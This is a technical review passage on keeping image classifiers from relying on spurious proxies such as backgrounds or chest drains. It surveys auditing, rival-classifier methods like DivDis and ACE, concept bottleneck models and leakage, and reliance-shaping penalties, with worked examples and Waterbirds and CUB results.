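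Adebayo and colleagues found that users need to inspect images containing the proxy. An ImageNet audit has an advantage over the methods in this experiment because it finds such images by searching for those that activate a unit most. If the top five images all show otters swimming, a reviewer can notice the water without having suspected it. A subtler shared feature, such as a slight blur, is harder to notice.

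### Auditing a model from the outside

These audits also require access to a network's activations, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use only the probabilities that a classifier returns. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of the class under investigation. The program calculates

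trend = current probability − running average of earlier probabilities.

Two language-model agents then revise the description. One suggests changes based on the trend and on how low the probability still is, and the other rewrites the text. The program also draws words from successful descriptions and keeps the five that score highest. The search stops after ten images in a row are classified as the target class, or after 1,000 rounds. At 15 seconds a round on two high-end processors, a full search takes just over four hours per class.

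A ResNet-50 often labeled pictures of water, waves and sea animals "snorkel". A vision transformer labeled scenes of someone typing "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. A person still has to decide whether water is acceptable evidence for a snorkel, unless the developer gives that job to a language model too. The image generator may also affect the results. If it adds a swimmer with a snorkel whenever the prompt mentions waves, "waves" will score highly even if the classifier responds only to the snorkel. Carnemolla and colleagues checked what had triggered the labels by inspecting heatmaps, which require access to the network's internals.

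They also tested the method on Waterbirds, starting from "a picture of a bird". A captioning model described the successful images, and its frequent terms included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used the terms to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 89.9% using the correct background tags and 62.6% after ordinary training, so the terms were accurate enough to be useful. But the researchers already knew that the background was the proxy, so the test doesn't show whether someone without that knowledge would have picked out "water" as a problem.

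The search works poorly when a feature is hard to put into words. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys have dense background foliage with subtle textures and shapes that a short description can't capture. Rewording the description barely changed the classifier's probability for "howler monkey", so the program had little to guide it and often failed to settle on an answer.

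## Labels with two readings: training rival classifiers and asking a person

Instead of auditing one trained network for bad features, developers can train several classifiers that all fit the labels, push them to disagree on new images, and show a person the images on which they disagree. The person only has to give the right label for each image, so nobody needs to list the proxies in advance.

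### The HappyFaces pictures

Aligned AI, a company where the researcher Stuart Armstrong worked on this problem, published a test case called HappyFaces. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces the word "SAD", so the labels could refer to either the expression or the word. Aligned AI expect an ordinary network to read the word, because it is more prominent than the expression.

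A second, unlabelled set also contains conflicting pictures, such as an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". An algorithm must use both sets to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words, without knowing which unlabelled pictures conflict. It can then show a person the unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". The developers keep the expression classifier if the person answers "sad" and the word classifier if the person answers "happy". That answer also determines the label for every other picture on which the classifiers disagree, so it is more informative than an ordinary label.

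The difficulty of the test depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures whose word and expression conflict. Two identical word classifiers would average 75%, because they would get all the words and half the expressions right. Only scores above 75% therefore count as success. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

### How DivDis trains the rivals

DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), trains one network with several heads. A head is a final layer that turns the network's shared activations into an answer. Training reduces

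loss = Σ fit(i) + λ₁ × Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ × Σ balance(i),

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one over pairs of heads.

- fit(i) is head i's error on the labelled images.
- I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent.
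- balance(i) measures how far head i's mix of answers on the unlabelled images is from the mix that developers expect. It stops a head from fitting the labelled images and then answering "happy" to everything else.

Lee and colleagues ask for heads that give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that reverses another head's answer on every unlabelled image still uses the same features. When the two answers are equally common, heads that always disagree have a mutual information of 1 bit, the same as heads that always agree.

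In the two-number bird example, suppose the background matches the bird in half of the unlabelled images. The bird-only rule and the background-only rule both fit the labels, and their answers on the unlabelled images are independent, so this pair has no penalty. Two copies of the rule that ordinary training finds would always agree and have a penalty of 1 bit.

### Choosing a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose between the heads. Developers can label the images on which the heads' answers differ most, or they can label a random sample. They can also compare the heads' attribution maps on the original training images, which requires no new labels. In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the two heads' maps highlighted different halves. Like click maps, these maps can't separate features that share pixels.

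For random sampling, Lee and colleagues proved that the following number of labels is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 0.5 and a probability of 95%, this gives 36 labels. With 64 heads and the same difference, it gives 63, so extra heads cost few extra labels. Choosing the images by disagreement is cheaper still. On the joined pictures, a single label found the better head, while random sampling took about 32.

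### Results under perfect confounding

Lee and colleagues removed from the Waterbirds training set every image whose background conflicts with the bird. For the unlabelled images, they used the original validation set, in which half the images have this conflict.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Training on the worst group (Sagawa and colleagues) | 47.1% |
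| Two separately trained networks, better one chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis without the balance term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row shows that asking a person helps little unless training has produced classifiers that really differ. The comparison with the first two rows favours DivDis, because those methods were trained without conflicting images. The 7.0% is also much lower than the 51.6% that Fel and colleagues measured for ordinary training on their own perfectly confounded version. In a fairer test, two other methods used labelled images from the new set, and DivDis did better with 4 such labels than either did with 128.

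DivDis doesn't always help. On celebrity photographs where the label was wavy hair and the proxy was high cheekbones, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

The researchers also tested a proxy that had arisen naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a diseased X-ray above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. The gain was small and required knowing about the proxy in advance, because the researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed a drain.

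### Training many different models

Developers can also make models differ without any new images. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a collection of classifiers and penalised pairs whose gradients pointed the same way on the training images. The penalty for each pair on each image is the dot product of the two gradients. In the bird example, two copies of the ordinary rule have a penalty of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2, while the bird-only and background-only rules have one of 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.

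Their test images were collages of four small pictures, and in training each picture predicted the label perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only one of the four pictures predicted the label. Guessing would give 50%. The DivDis figures come from Lee and colleagues, who repeated the test.

| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothes | CIFAR-10 photographs |
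|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only this picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 diverse models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 diverse models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Thirty-two classifiers trained with different random seeds all relied on the handwritten digits. Adding the gradient penalty produced classifiers that used the other pictures in the collages, but even 96 models did not reach the accuracy that was possible on the photographs. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their version of the gradient method produced only digit classifiers, while DivDis worked about as well as before.

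Teney and colleagues stress that choosing a model still requires outside information. Their method postpones the choice until after training, when developers can choose using a few labelled images or an expert's inspection.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and his collaborators see the choice between readings as one case of a more general problem. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the context where it was defined to a more general one. This is difficult because the features or concepts that a model depends on shift as the world changes. They call this shift model splintering. Aligned AI gives the example of a system trained on data about adults that then encounters a child. Franklin and colleagues argue that AI systems must be able to extrapolate concepts to pursue what people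 want.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, state the problem formally. A human concept C matches every label in the training data. The task is to find a classifier that matches C on new images, using only the labelled training images and unlabelled new ones. Under perfect confounding, several concepts match every training label, so the researchers first aim for a set of classifiers, one for each such concept, and then use a few labels to choose among them. They acknowledge that the right classifier may be some combination of those in the set.

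HappyFaces is an easy case because people already have both concepts, expression and written word, and know which one they meant. Deciding whether "pedestrian" includes someone on a new kind of electric scooter is harder. Two engineers might disagree, and their earlier use of the word might not settle the matter. They would then have to decide what the concept should cover, rather than report what they had already meant. AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses whether an extrapolation is unique and whether concept extrapolation is possible.

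### The unlabelled images must contain the conflict

If the ducks in the new photographs are also on water, a bird classifier and a background classifier give the same answers, so no method based on disagreement can separate them. Developers who don't know the proxy can't easily check for this.

DivDis can also fail when conflicts are too rare. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled birds are on the wrong background and both answers are equally common. The correct pair of heads, one for birds and one for backgrounds, then has a mutual information of 0.53 bits. A pair that disagrees on an arbitrary half of the images can have zero mutual information, so the DivDis objective scores the wrong pair as better.

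*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this dependence. On pictures that joined digits to photographs, DivDis worked best when half of the unlabelled images conflicted. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, worked best when all of them conflicted. With other proportions, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

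ACE, the method Daniels and colleagues propose, trains its heads to disagree on only some of the images. Developers set a lower limit on the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a limit of 10%, a two-head version finds the 50 images on which head A most probably answers "landbird" and head B "waterbird", and the 50 most probable cases of the reverse. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently on those images only.

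Across six image and text datasets, ACE with a limit of 10% did better than the other methods when 10% of the unlabelled examples conflicted. With a limit of 50%, it did best when at least 50% conflicted but poorly below that. Developers therefore have to estimate how often an unknown proxy fails. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the limit until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they used the test results to decide how much worse counts as noticeable.

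On the original Waterbirds training set, which includes the 5% of conflicting images, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE and 67.7% for DivDis, a difference well within the variation between runs. ACE's other head classified the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so ACE separated the two concepts more cleanly.

Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained models to disagree on the training images that were hardest to classify, so they could use all of ImageNet without a separate set of unusual images. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. But when confounding is perfect, even the hard images contain no conflicts, so this method can't replace new photographs.

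A single model's uncertainty is a poor way to find the conflicts. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a proxy can be confident and wrong on the images that would correct it. In the bird example, the ordinary rule gives a waterbird over land a score of −0.6, well away from zero. A program that asked a person about images with scores near zero would skip that image and ask about faint or blurred ones. Rival classifiers avoid this problem because one can be confidently right where the other is confidently wrong.

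### The number of readings

One question was enough for HappyFaces only because the algorithm had already narrowed the readings to two. A reader of Aligned AI's post suggested first sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, one for each combination of expression and word. The existing labels determine the answer for two of the clusters. Each of the other two could be "happy" or "sad", which gives four readings: follow the expression, follow the word, answer "happy" if either cue is happy, or answer "happy" only if both are. If a person labels the unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as "sad", that answer fits both the first reading and the last.

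DivDis tends to exclude the two combined readings. If the four kinds of picture are equally common, 75% of pictures count as "happy" under one of these readings and 25% under the other, so a balance term set to 50% penalises both. The expected mix of labels is therefore part of the specification, and a 50% target would exclude the right reading if the developers wanted the model to use both cues.

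The number of possible readings grows very quickly with the number of cues. If k two-valued cues always agree in training, the training labels cover only two of the 2^k combinations. There are 2^(2^k − 2) ways to label the rest, which is 4 for two cues, 64 for three and 16,384 for four. If a classifier can label each image independently, there are 2^n possible readings for n unlabelled images.

Benoit and colleagues proved that disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that any of the rivals is useful. Suppose two new images both show waterbirds, and three classifiers answer "landbird, landbird", "waterbird, landbird" and "landbird, waterbird". Each pair disagrees on at least half of the images, yet no classifier gets more than half right. The same can happen with 2n − 1 classifiers and n images. In their experiments on perfectly confounded Waterbirds, raising the number of DivDis heads from two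 to five left the best head's worst-group accuracy at about 50% for one pretrained network.

The rivals are useful because the network learns some features more readily than others, and which features these are depends on its design and earlier training. Benoit and colleagues tried several pretrained networks, including vision transformers. The best beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both of their datasets. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well a network would do. The network with the third-highest ImageNet accuracy, a transformer trained without labels by a method called DINO, failed completely with DivDis on both datasets. Newer pretrained networks may represent more of the features that people care about, but developers would still have to find one that suits their task.

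### Heads that mix the intended feature with a proxy

The person chooses between heads by their answers, so the chosen head may still rely partly on a proxy. In the bird example, the rule w_s = 0.6, w_b = 0.2 fits the labels and scores 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for a waterbird over land. It gets every ordinary conflict right, so labelling more of them would not reveal that it also uses the background. If the land signal is twice as strong as usual, the score becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the answer is wrong.

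Teney and colleagues warn that a small collection of models may contain only ones that combine the intended feature with proxies, while a large one may split the intended feature across several models. Daniels and colleagues add that heads may learn to disagree using features unrelated to the task. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) partly addresses splitting by keeping many heads instead of selecting one, and giving more weight to those that best fit a few labelled examples. This can reassemble a feature spread over several heads, but it can't recover one that none of them learned.

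### What the person has to know

With two heads and one question, a single mistake selects the wrong classifier, so if people mislabel 5% of such images, developers would choose wrongly 5% of the time. Taking the majority answer over three images would reduce this to 0.7%, provided that the mistakes are independent. Asking more questions doesn't help if the person relies on the same proxy as the wrong classifier, for instance by identifying a blurred bird from the lake behind it.

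Even a correct answer can select the wrong head. Waterbirds reportedly labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Suppose the image shows one of these species on land. The bird head has learned the dataset's label and predicts "waterbird", while the background head predicts "landbird". An ornithologist would say "landbird", so the developers would keep the head that uses only the background. They could catch the error by asking about several species, or by asking the ornithologist to explain the answer.

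## Bird photographs: naming the concepts a classifier may use or must ignore

People can label the images on which rival classifiers disagree without naming the feature that decided their answer. Birdwatchers can often name the features they use, because they tell species apart by attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Developers can use these names during training by listing the concepts a classifier may use or those it must ignore.

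### Predicting attributes before species

A list of permitted concepts is the basis of the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The network g turns an image x into one score for each concept on a list, such as "has black wings". The network f then predicts the label from those scores alone:

predicted label = f(g(x)).

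Developers convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match people's answers about that concept. People must therefore annotate the training images with concepts as well as labels.

Koh and colleagues used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators had recorded 312 attributes for each photograph. The researchers kept 112 and settled disagreements by majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, they labeled every crow as having black wings.

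They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent: g learns concepts from images, and f learns species from people's concept labels.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, but f learns from the scores that g produces.
- Joint: both parts learn together, minimising the error on species plus λ times the error on concepts.

To test whether the models relied on backgrounds, the researchers made a dataset called TravelingBirds by pasting the birds onto photographs of places. They paired each species with its own kind of place for training, then shuffled the pairs for the test. Robins, for example, might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

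| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models made fewer errors than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each attribute, so red wings, for example, appear against many kinds of background. In principle, a network could still predict the attribute from the background, since each kind of background is paired with one species. But it would have to learn all the backgrounds that go with red wings, which is presumably harder than learning what red wings look like.

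This protection depends on the data. In a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, an attribute shared by all the waterbirds and none of the landbirds would appear in exactly the photographs that show water, so g could learn to detect the water instead. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary list of concepts does not necessarily make a model more robust. Even with 112 bird attributes, their models misclassified almost half of the TravelingBirds test images. Five years later, *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reported a similar result for a linear bottleneck model, which was 79.8% accurate on ordinary bird photographs and 51.8% accurate on TravelingBirds.

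A bottleneck also lets people correct the model while it is in use. A birdwatcher who sees that the model got the wing colour wrong can change that score, and f then recomputes the species. Simulated corrections improved accuracy substantially on the bird photographs. They also improved it on knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs and the label was the severity of arthritis.

### Leakage

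Corrections make sense only if a concept score measures what its name suggests. Leakage occurs when the score carries information that the true answer to the concept's question would not.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer was always no, so the true answers could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two scores, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers explain that a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Images that all deserve a "no" can therefore get different scores, and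 the second network can use the differences.

The concept network in this experiment was trained without the odd and even labels. Joint training further encourages leakage because it rewards g for any score that helps f. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with only one concept each. Jointly trained models had a root mean square error of 0.44 to 0.50 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a model given the true value of the same concept. The jointly trained scores must have contained information about the knee beyond the concept.

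Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition that uses mutual information. Let C be the true answer for one concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Task leakage means that

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

so the representation reveals more about the label than the true answer would. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept's true answer in place of Y.

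Rounding every score to yes or no before f receives it still lets g encode the species, because rounding doesn't control how g arrives at its answers. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to identify 200 species, so 112 answers leave plenty of room. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) nevertheless treats models that round their scores and learn their concepts separately from the task as free of leakage by definition. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the related objection that training a representation to predict a concept does not force it to contain only that concept.

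### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Because of the majority vote, every photograph of a species has the same 112 answers, so a network that recognises the species can get them all right without examining the wings or the beak. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these shared answers with what the annotator had recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed only 82% of the time. They may differ because a bird's legs are out of view, for example, or because the sexes have different plumage. The bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues trained matched the shared answers about 97% of the time. According to the audit, a model can match them that often only by giving the species' typical answers for attributes it cannot see.

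Saralajew and colleagues also tested classifiers that received only the attributes annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottleneck models usually exceed 70%. Accuracy above 37.5% is possible because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and made mistakes, and because an image can show shades of colour that a yes-or-no answer omits. Still, the gap is large enough to question whether the bottleneck models' concept scores contain information beyond the named attributes.

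The researchers limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They trained networks on the shared concept answers alone, froze the networks, and fitted a linear classifier to their scores. With a ResNet-50, which can use most of the image, the classifier reached 72% accuracy on species. With BagNets, which use only small squares, it reached 43% for squares 33 pixels wide, 32% for 17 pixels and 16% for 9 pixels. So most of the species information in the ResNet's scores came from beyond a small patch. Some of the drop occurred because the BagNets predicted the concepts less accurately, since a 9-pixel square is too small to show a wing pattern.

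Even a network limited to small patches may rely on the wrong patch. The researchers checked where each score of the 33-pixel network peaked. For concepts about the head, the peak was near the head 80% of the time, but for concepts about the body, it was near the body only 18% of the time. The network was often using the head, which identifies a species well, as a proxy for the wings and tail. Training on the annotators' separate answers for each photograph lowered the head figure to 59% and raised the body figure to 46%. This supports the finding in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) that a model can link concepts to the right parts of an image if the concepts don't always appear together in the training data.

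Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept with a list of numbers and also give it a single score from 0 to 1. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The scores therefore gave little warning that the prediction depended on the blurred part. Correcting a score would also be unreliable, because f has learned to use the "curved beak" score as evidence of whatever that score really tracks.

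### Incomplete lists

Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal attributes omits scales, a model that uses only the list will have trouble recognising reptiles. On this view, leakage is benign when it supplies information the list lacks and the model still answers well after people fill in the true concept values.

That standard is reasonable for a developer who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to make corrections. It helps less against an unknown shortcut, because a channel that can carry information about the missing scales can also carry information about the water behind a duck. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. But when a bottleneck is used as a specification, its list of concepts is meant to keep such features out.

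### Concepts without annotations

Annotating thousands of photographs is expensive, so many recent bottleneck models take their concepts from language models and use a vision-language model such as CLIP to score them. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found that the list of concepts makes almost no difference in several influential designs. These designs compute the concept scores as weighted sums of a network's activations and then the label from weighted sums of those scores, which is equivalent to computing the label from weighted sums of the activations directly.

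A small example shows how concept names can fail to restrict what a classifier uses. Suppose the activations are the bird signal s and the background signal b, and the two concept scores are c₁ = s + b and c₂ = s − b. Whatever the concepts are called, the classifier f can recover the bird as 0.5c₁ + 0.5c₂ or the background as 0.5c₁ − 0.5c₂. When Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

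They address this by adding a nonlinear step between the activations and the concept scores. A poor list of concepts then lowers accuracy, so developers can at least detect an irrelevant list. But a score for "webbed feet" may still partly track a proxy such as water, as with the earlier rules about truck wheels.

### Deleting concepts from the list

If a model's list of concepts includes backgrounds, a person can cross them out. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had people inspect a model's concepts and mark the undesirable ones, such as "beach" or "grass" for birds, in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. They argue that deletion alone is not enough, because the remaining concepts may still carry some information about the background, and a model that relied heavily on the background may have learned little else.

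*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports results on Waterbirds for both deleting background concepts and retraining without them. Deleting them from the paper's own model raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 percentage points but lowered it on waterbirds over water by 53. Retraining with only bird concepts was much safer, improving accuracy on both kinds of picture where bird and background don't match by 6 to 13 points, for that model and for a linear one.

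Enouen and Galhotra retrain with weights that make the deleted concepts useless for predicting the label. They record each training image's scores for those concepts, then make a second copy of the records in which they shuffle the labels. A small classifier estimates the probability p that a given record comes from the shuffled copy, and the image gets the weight

u = p / (1 − p).

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 5% of birds are on the wrong background. Shuffling raises that share to 50%, so each mismatched bird gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each matched bird gets 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, which makes the two groups count equally overall. The researchers also blend unwanted backgrounds into some matched pictures, for example by adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water. Worst-group accuracy improved by up to 26% over the original models.

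Under perfect confounding, only the blended pictures can supply the missing combinations.

### Penalising reliance on a named concept

Reliance shaping, which Fel and colleagues proposed in November 2026, needs neither a list of permitted concepts nor mismatched training examples with labels. Developers name a concept that the model must ignore, and training penalises the model for using it. The researchers write the specification as a constraint:

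minimise R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights, R is its error on the labels, ω measures how far it breaks the rule, and ε is the amount of violation that developers will tolerate. In practice they minimise a single sum,

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ × ω(θ),

in which a larger λ makes breaking the rule more costly.

To measure reliance, they divide the network at a chosen layer. The part below it turns an image into a list of activations z, and the part above it, the readout, turns z into a score s(z) for a label. A concept direction v is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes, scaled to length 1. The gradient form of the penalty is

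ω = average of (∇s(z) · v)²,

where ∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Its product with v is how fast the score changes when the activations move in the concept's direction. If v stands for the background and the penalty is zero, a small change in the background leaves the score where it was.

This penalty resembles those that engineers combine with masks or click maps, but it applies to internal activations instead of pixels, so it can target a property that has no fixed place in the image. Fel and colleagues also explain why the penalty should use the score's gradient rather than the error's. Under a squared-error loss, the error's gradient is zero on any image that the model fits perfectly, even if it does so using only the background.

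The gradient form of the penalty is one of seven they tried. Another replaces an image's background coordinate (its position along v) with another image's and penalises the change in score. For a linear readout with weights w, each of the seven is a constant times (w · v)². So if some linear readout fits the labels as well as possible without using the concept, all seven lead to such a readout for any positive λ.

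### Finding the background direction

To find v, the researchers took 64 birds and showed each on both a water background and a land background, making 128 images. They subtracted the average activations on land from the average activations on water:

δ = average of (z_water − z_land), v = δ / ‖δ‖.

Each bird appears once on each side, so its features largely cancel out, leaving the background. This doesn't require anyone to label which birds are waterbirds.

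Another common way to find a concept direction is to train a linear classifier to detect the concept and use its weights. Fel and colleagues show that a good detection direction can be a poor one to penalise. We can see why by extending the two-number example. Suppose the network mixes the two signals, so that its activations are

z₁ = s + 0.6b and z₂ = 0.8b,

with b = 2s in every training image as before. Changing only the background moves the activations in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is what the difference of averages gives. A detector would look only at z₂, because z₁ also varies with the bird, so its direction is (0, 1). The table shows the readout with the smallest weights that fits the training images and has no penalty.

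| Direction penalised | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Score in training | Score with background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.22 | s | −0.41s |
| Detection, (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0 | s | −0.09s |
| Difference of averages, (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.75 | s | s |

Penalising the detection direction makes the readout ignore z₂, but z₁ also contains the background, so the readout still gets reversed images wrong. Penalising the difference of averages gives the readout z₁ − 0.75z₂, which equals s exactly. This readout uses z₂ to subtract the background from z₁, so it was a mistake to forbid any use of z₂.

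The experimental results are consistent with this. The researchers froze DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, and trained only a readout on perfectly confounded Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of averages and about 80% with a direction chosen for detection. A different kind of detector, fitted by least squares, reached only 61% to 63%. In a separate comparison, all seven forms of the penalty exceeded 94% with the difference of averages, so the method can do better than 90% on a frozen network.

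### Results when the whole network can change

Fel and colleagues then trained all of DINOv2 on the same 2,066 birds. A network can shift how it represents a penalised concept during training, so they recomputed the direction from the paired images every 100 steps. Ordinary training had reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Accuracy was between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty at the last layer, depending on the form of the penalty, and between 85.9% and 93.8% with it at a middle layer.

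Each group in the test set has 128 images, so the gap between 93% and 97.7% is about six images, and the ranking of the seven forms is uncertain. The improvement over ordinary training is far too large for the small group size to cast doubt on it. Images generated to raise the labels' scores showed branches and water for the ordinary model, but birds for the penalised models.

Other methods can also do well without labelled counterexamples. DivDis, which trains rival heads, reached 82.4% on an earlier perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% with a method that trains a model to ignore backgrounds before it learns the bird labels. These studies used different pretrained networks and pictures, so the figures don't show which method is best.

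The 128 paired images deserve as much attention as the penalty, because they contain combinations that the training set lacks. Half of them show a bird on the wrong background. Someone who can make such pairs could instead require the model to give the same answer for both images, or have an ornithologist label them and add them to the training set. Reliance shaping has the advantage of needing few pairs and no bird labels, so a person who can't tell a gull from a cuckoo could prepare them. But that person must already suspect that the model relies on the background, and be able to change it without changing the bird. Pairs that differ only in a patient's age or in the texture of a tissue sample would be much harder to make.

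### Rules that depend on the image

Developers may want a model to ignore a feature in some images and use it in others. Fel and colleagues express this by switching the penalty on only in a stated context:

ω = average of Σ_k [context k is present] × (∇s(z) · v_k)²,

where the bracket is 1 if the context is present and 0 if it is not, and v_k is the direction of the attribute to ignore in that context.

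Their main example is the English springer, a breed of spaniel. The rule is to rely on the tongue when it is visible and otherwise on the ears. Under the formula, a visible tongue could trigger a penalty for using the ears. No one had to mark tongues or ears in the training photographs because the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Theirs had 300 patterns, with about 16 active at a time. Some corresponded to parts of the dog, so they could serve both as contexts and as attributes to ignore.

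The researchers trained readouts on a frozen DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. Attribution maps for the ordinary readout spread over the dog's head. Maps for the readout trained with the rule concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and moved to the ears when it was not. To check the maps, the researchers also covered parts of the images and measured how far the label's score fell.

They report detailed masking results for other classes. One golf-ball readout followed the rule "use the tee if there is one, otherwise the ball". On pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the readout's score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. On pictures without a tee, it behaved like a readout trained to use the ball. They also trained two chainsaw readouts, one to use the saw and one to use the wood being cut. Covering the saw lowered the first readout's score by about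 63%, and covering the wood lowered the second's by about 75%. Neither readout depended much on the other region.

So the method can make a model follow a bad rule as readily as a good one. Another golf-ball readout learned to rely on a photographer's watermark whenever one was present. The spaniel rule isn't obviously a good one either, since many other breeds have visible tongues. These experiments show that the method can control which features a readout uses, but someone who understands the task still has to choose them.

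### What someone must name first

Both approaches depend on a person to name concepts, but omitting one causes different problems. A bottleneck whose list lacks a useful attribute either loses accuracy or makes up for the omission through leakage. With a reliance penalty, the model can keep using a proxy that nobody named, such as the camera tint in the earlier three-signal example, without any warning. A bottleneck that used only listed attributes such as wing colour and beak shape would exclude the tint even if nobody had noticed it, but the audit by Saralajew and colleagues suggests that current models on bird photographs do not meet that condition.

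Forbidding the background also doesn't ensure that a model uses the bird. It works on Waterbirds because the bird is nearly all that remains. An ordinary photograph may also contain a feeder, a perch, a ringed leg or a watermark, and a penalty on water doesn't stop the model from using any of them. To add each one to the list, somebody has to think of it or find a way to search the model's own features for candidates. Fel and colleagues tried such a search on chest X-rays, with a language model as the judge.

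## Chest X-rays: letting a language model judge which features are irrelevant

Fel and colleagues tested whether a language model could name the features that a classifier should ignore when diagnosing pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or completely collapses. As in the DivDis experiment on X-rays, the well-known proxy is the chest drain, a clearly visible tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

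### Patients with and without drains

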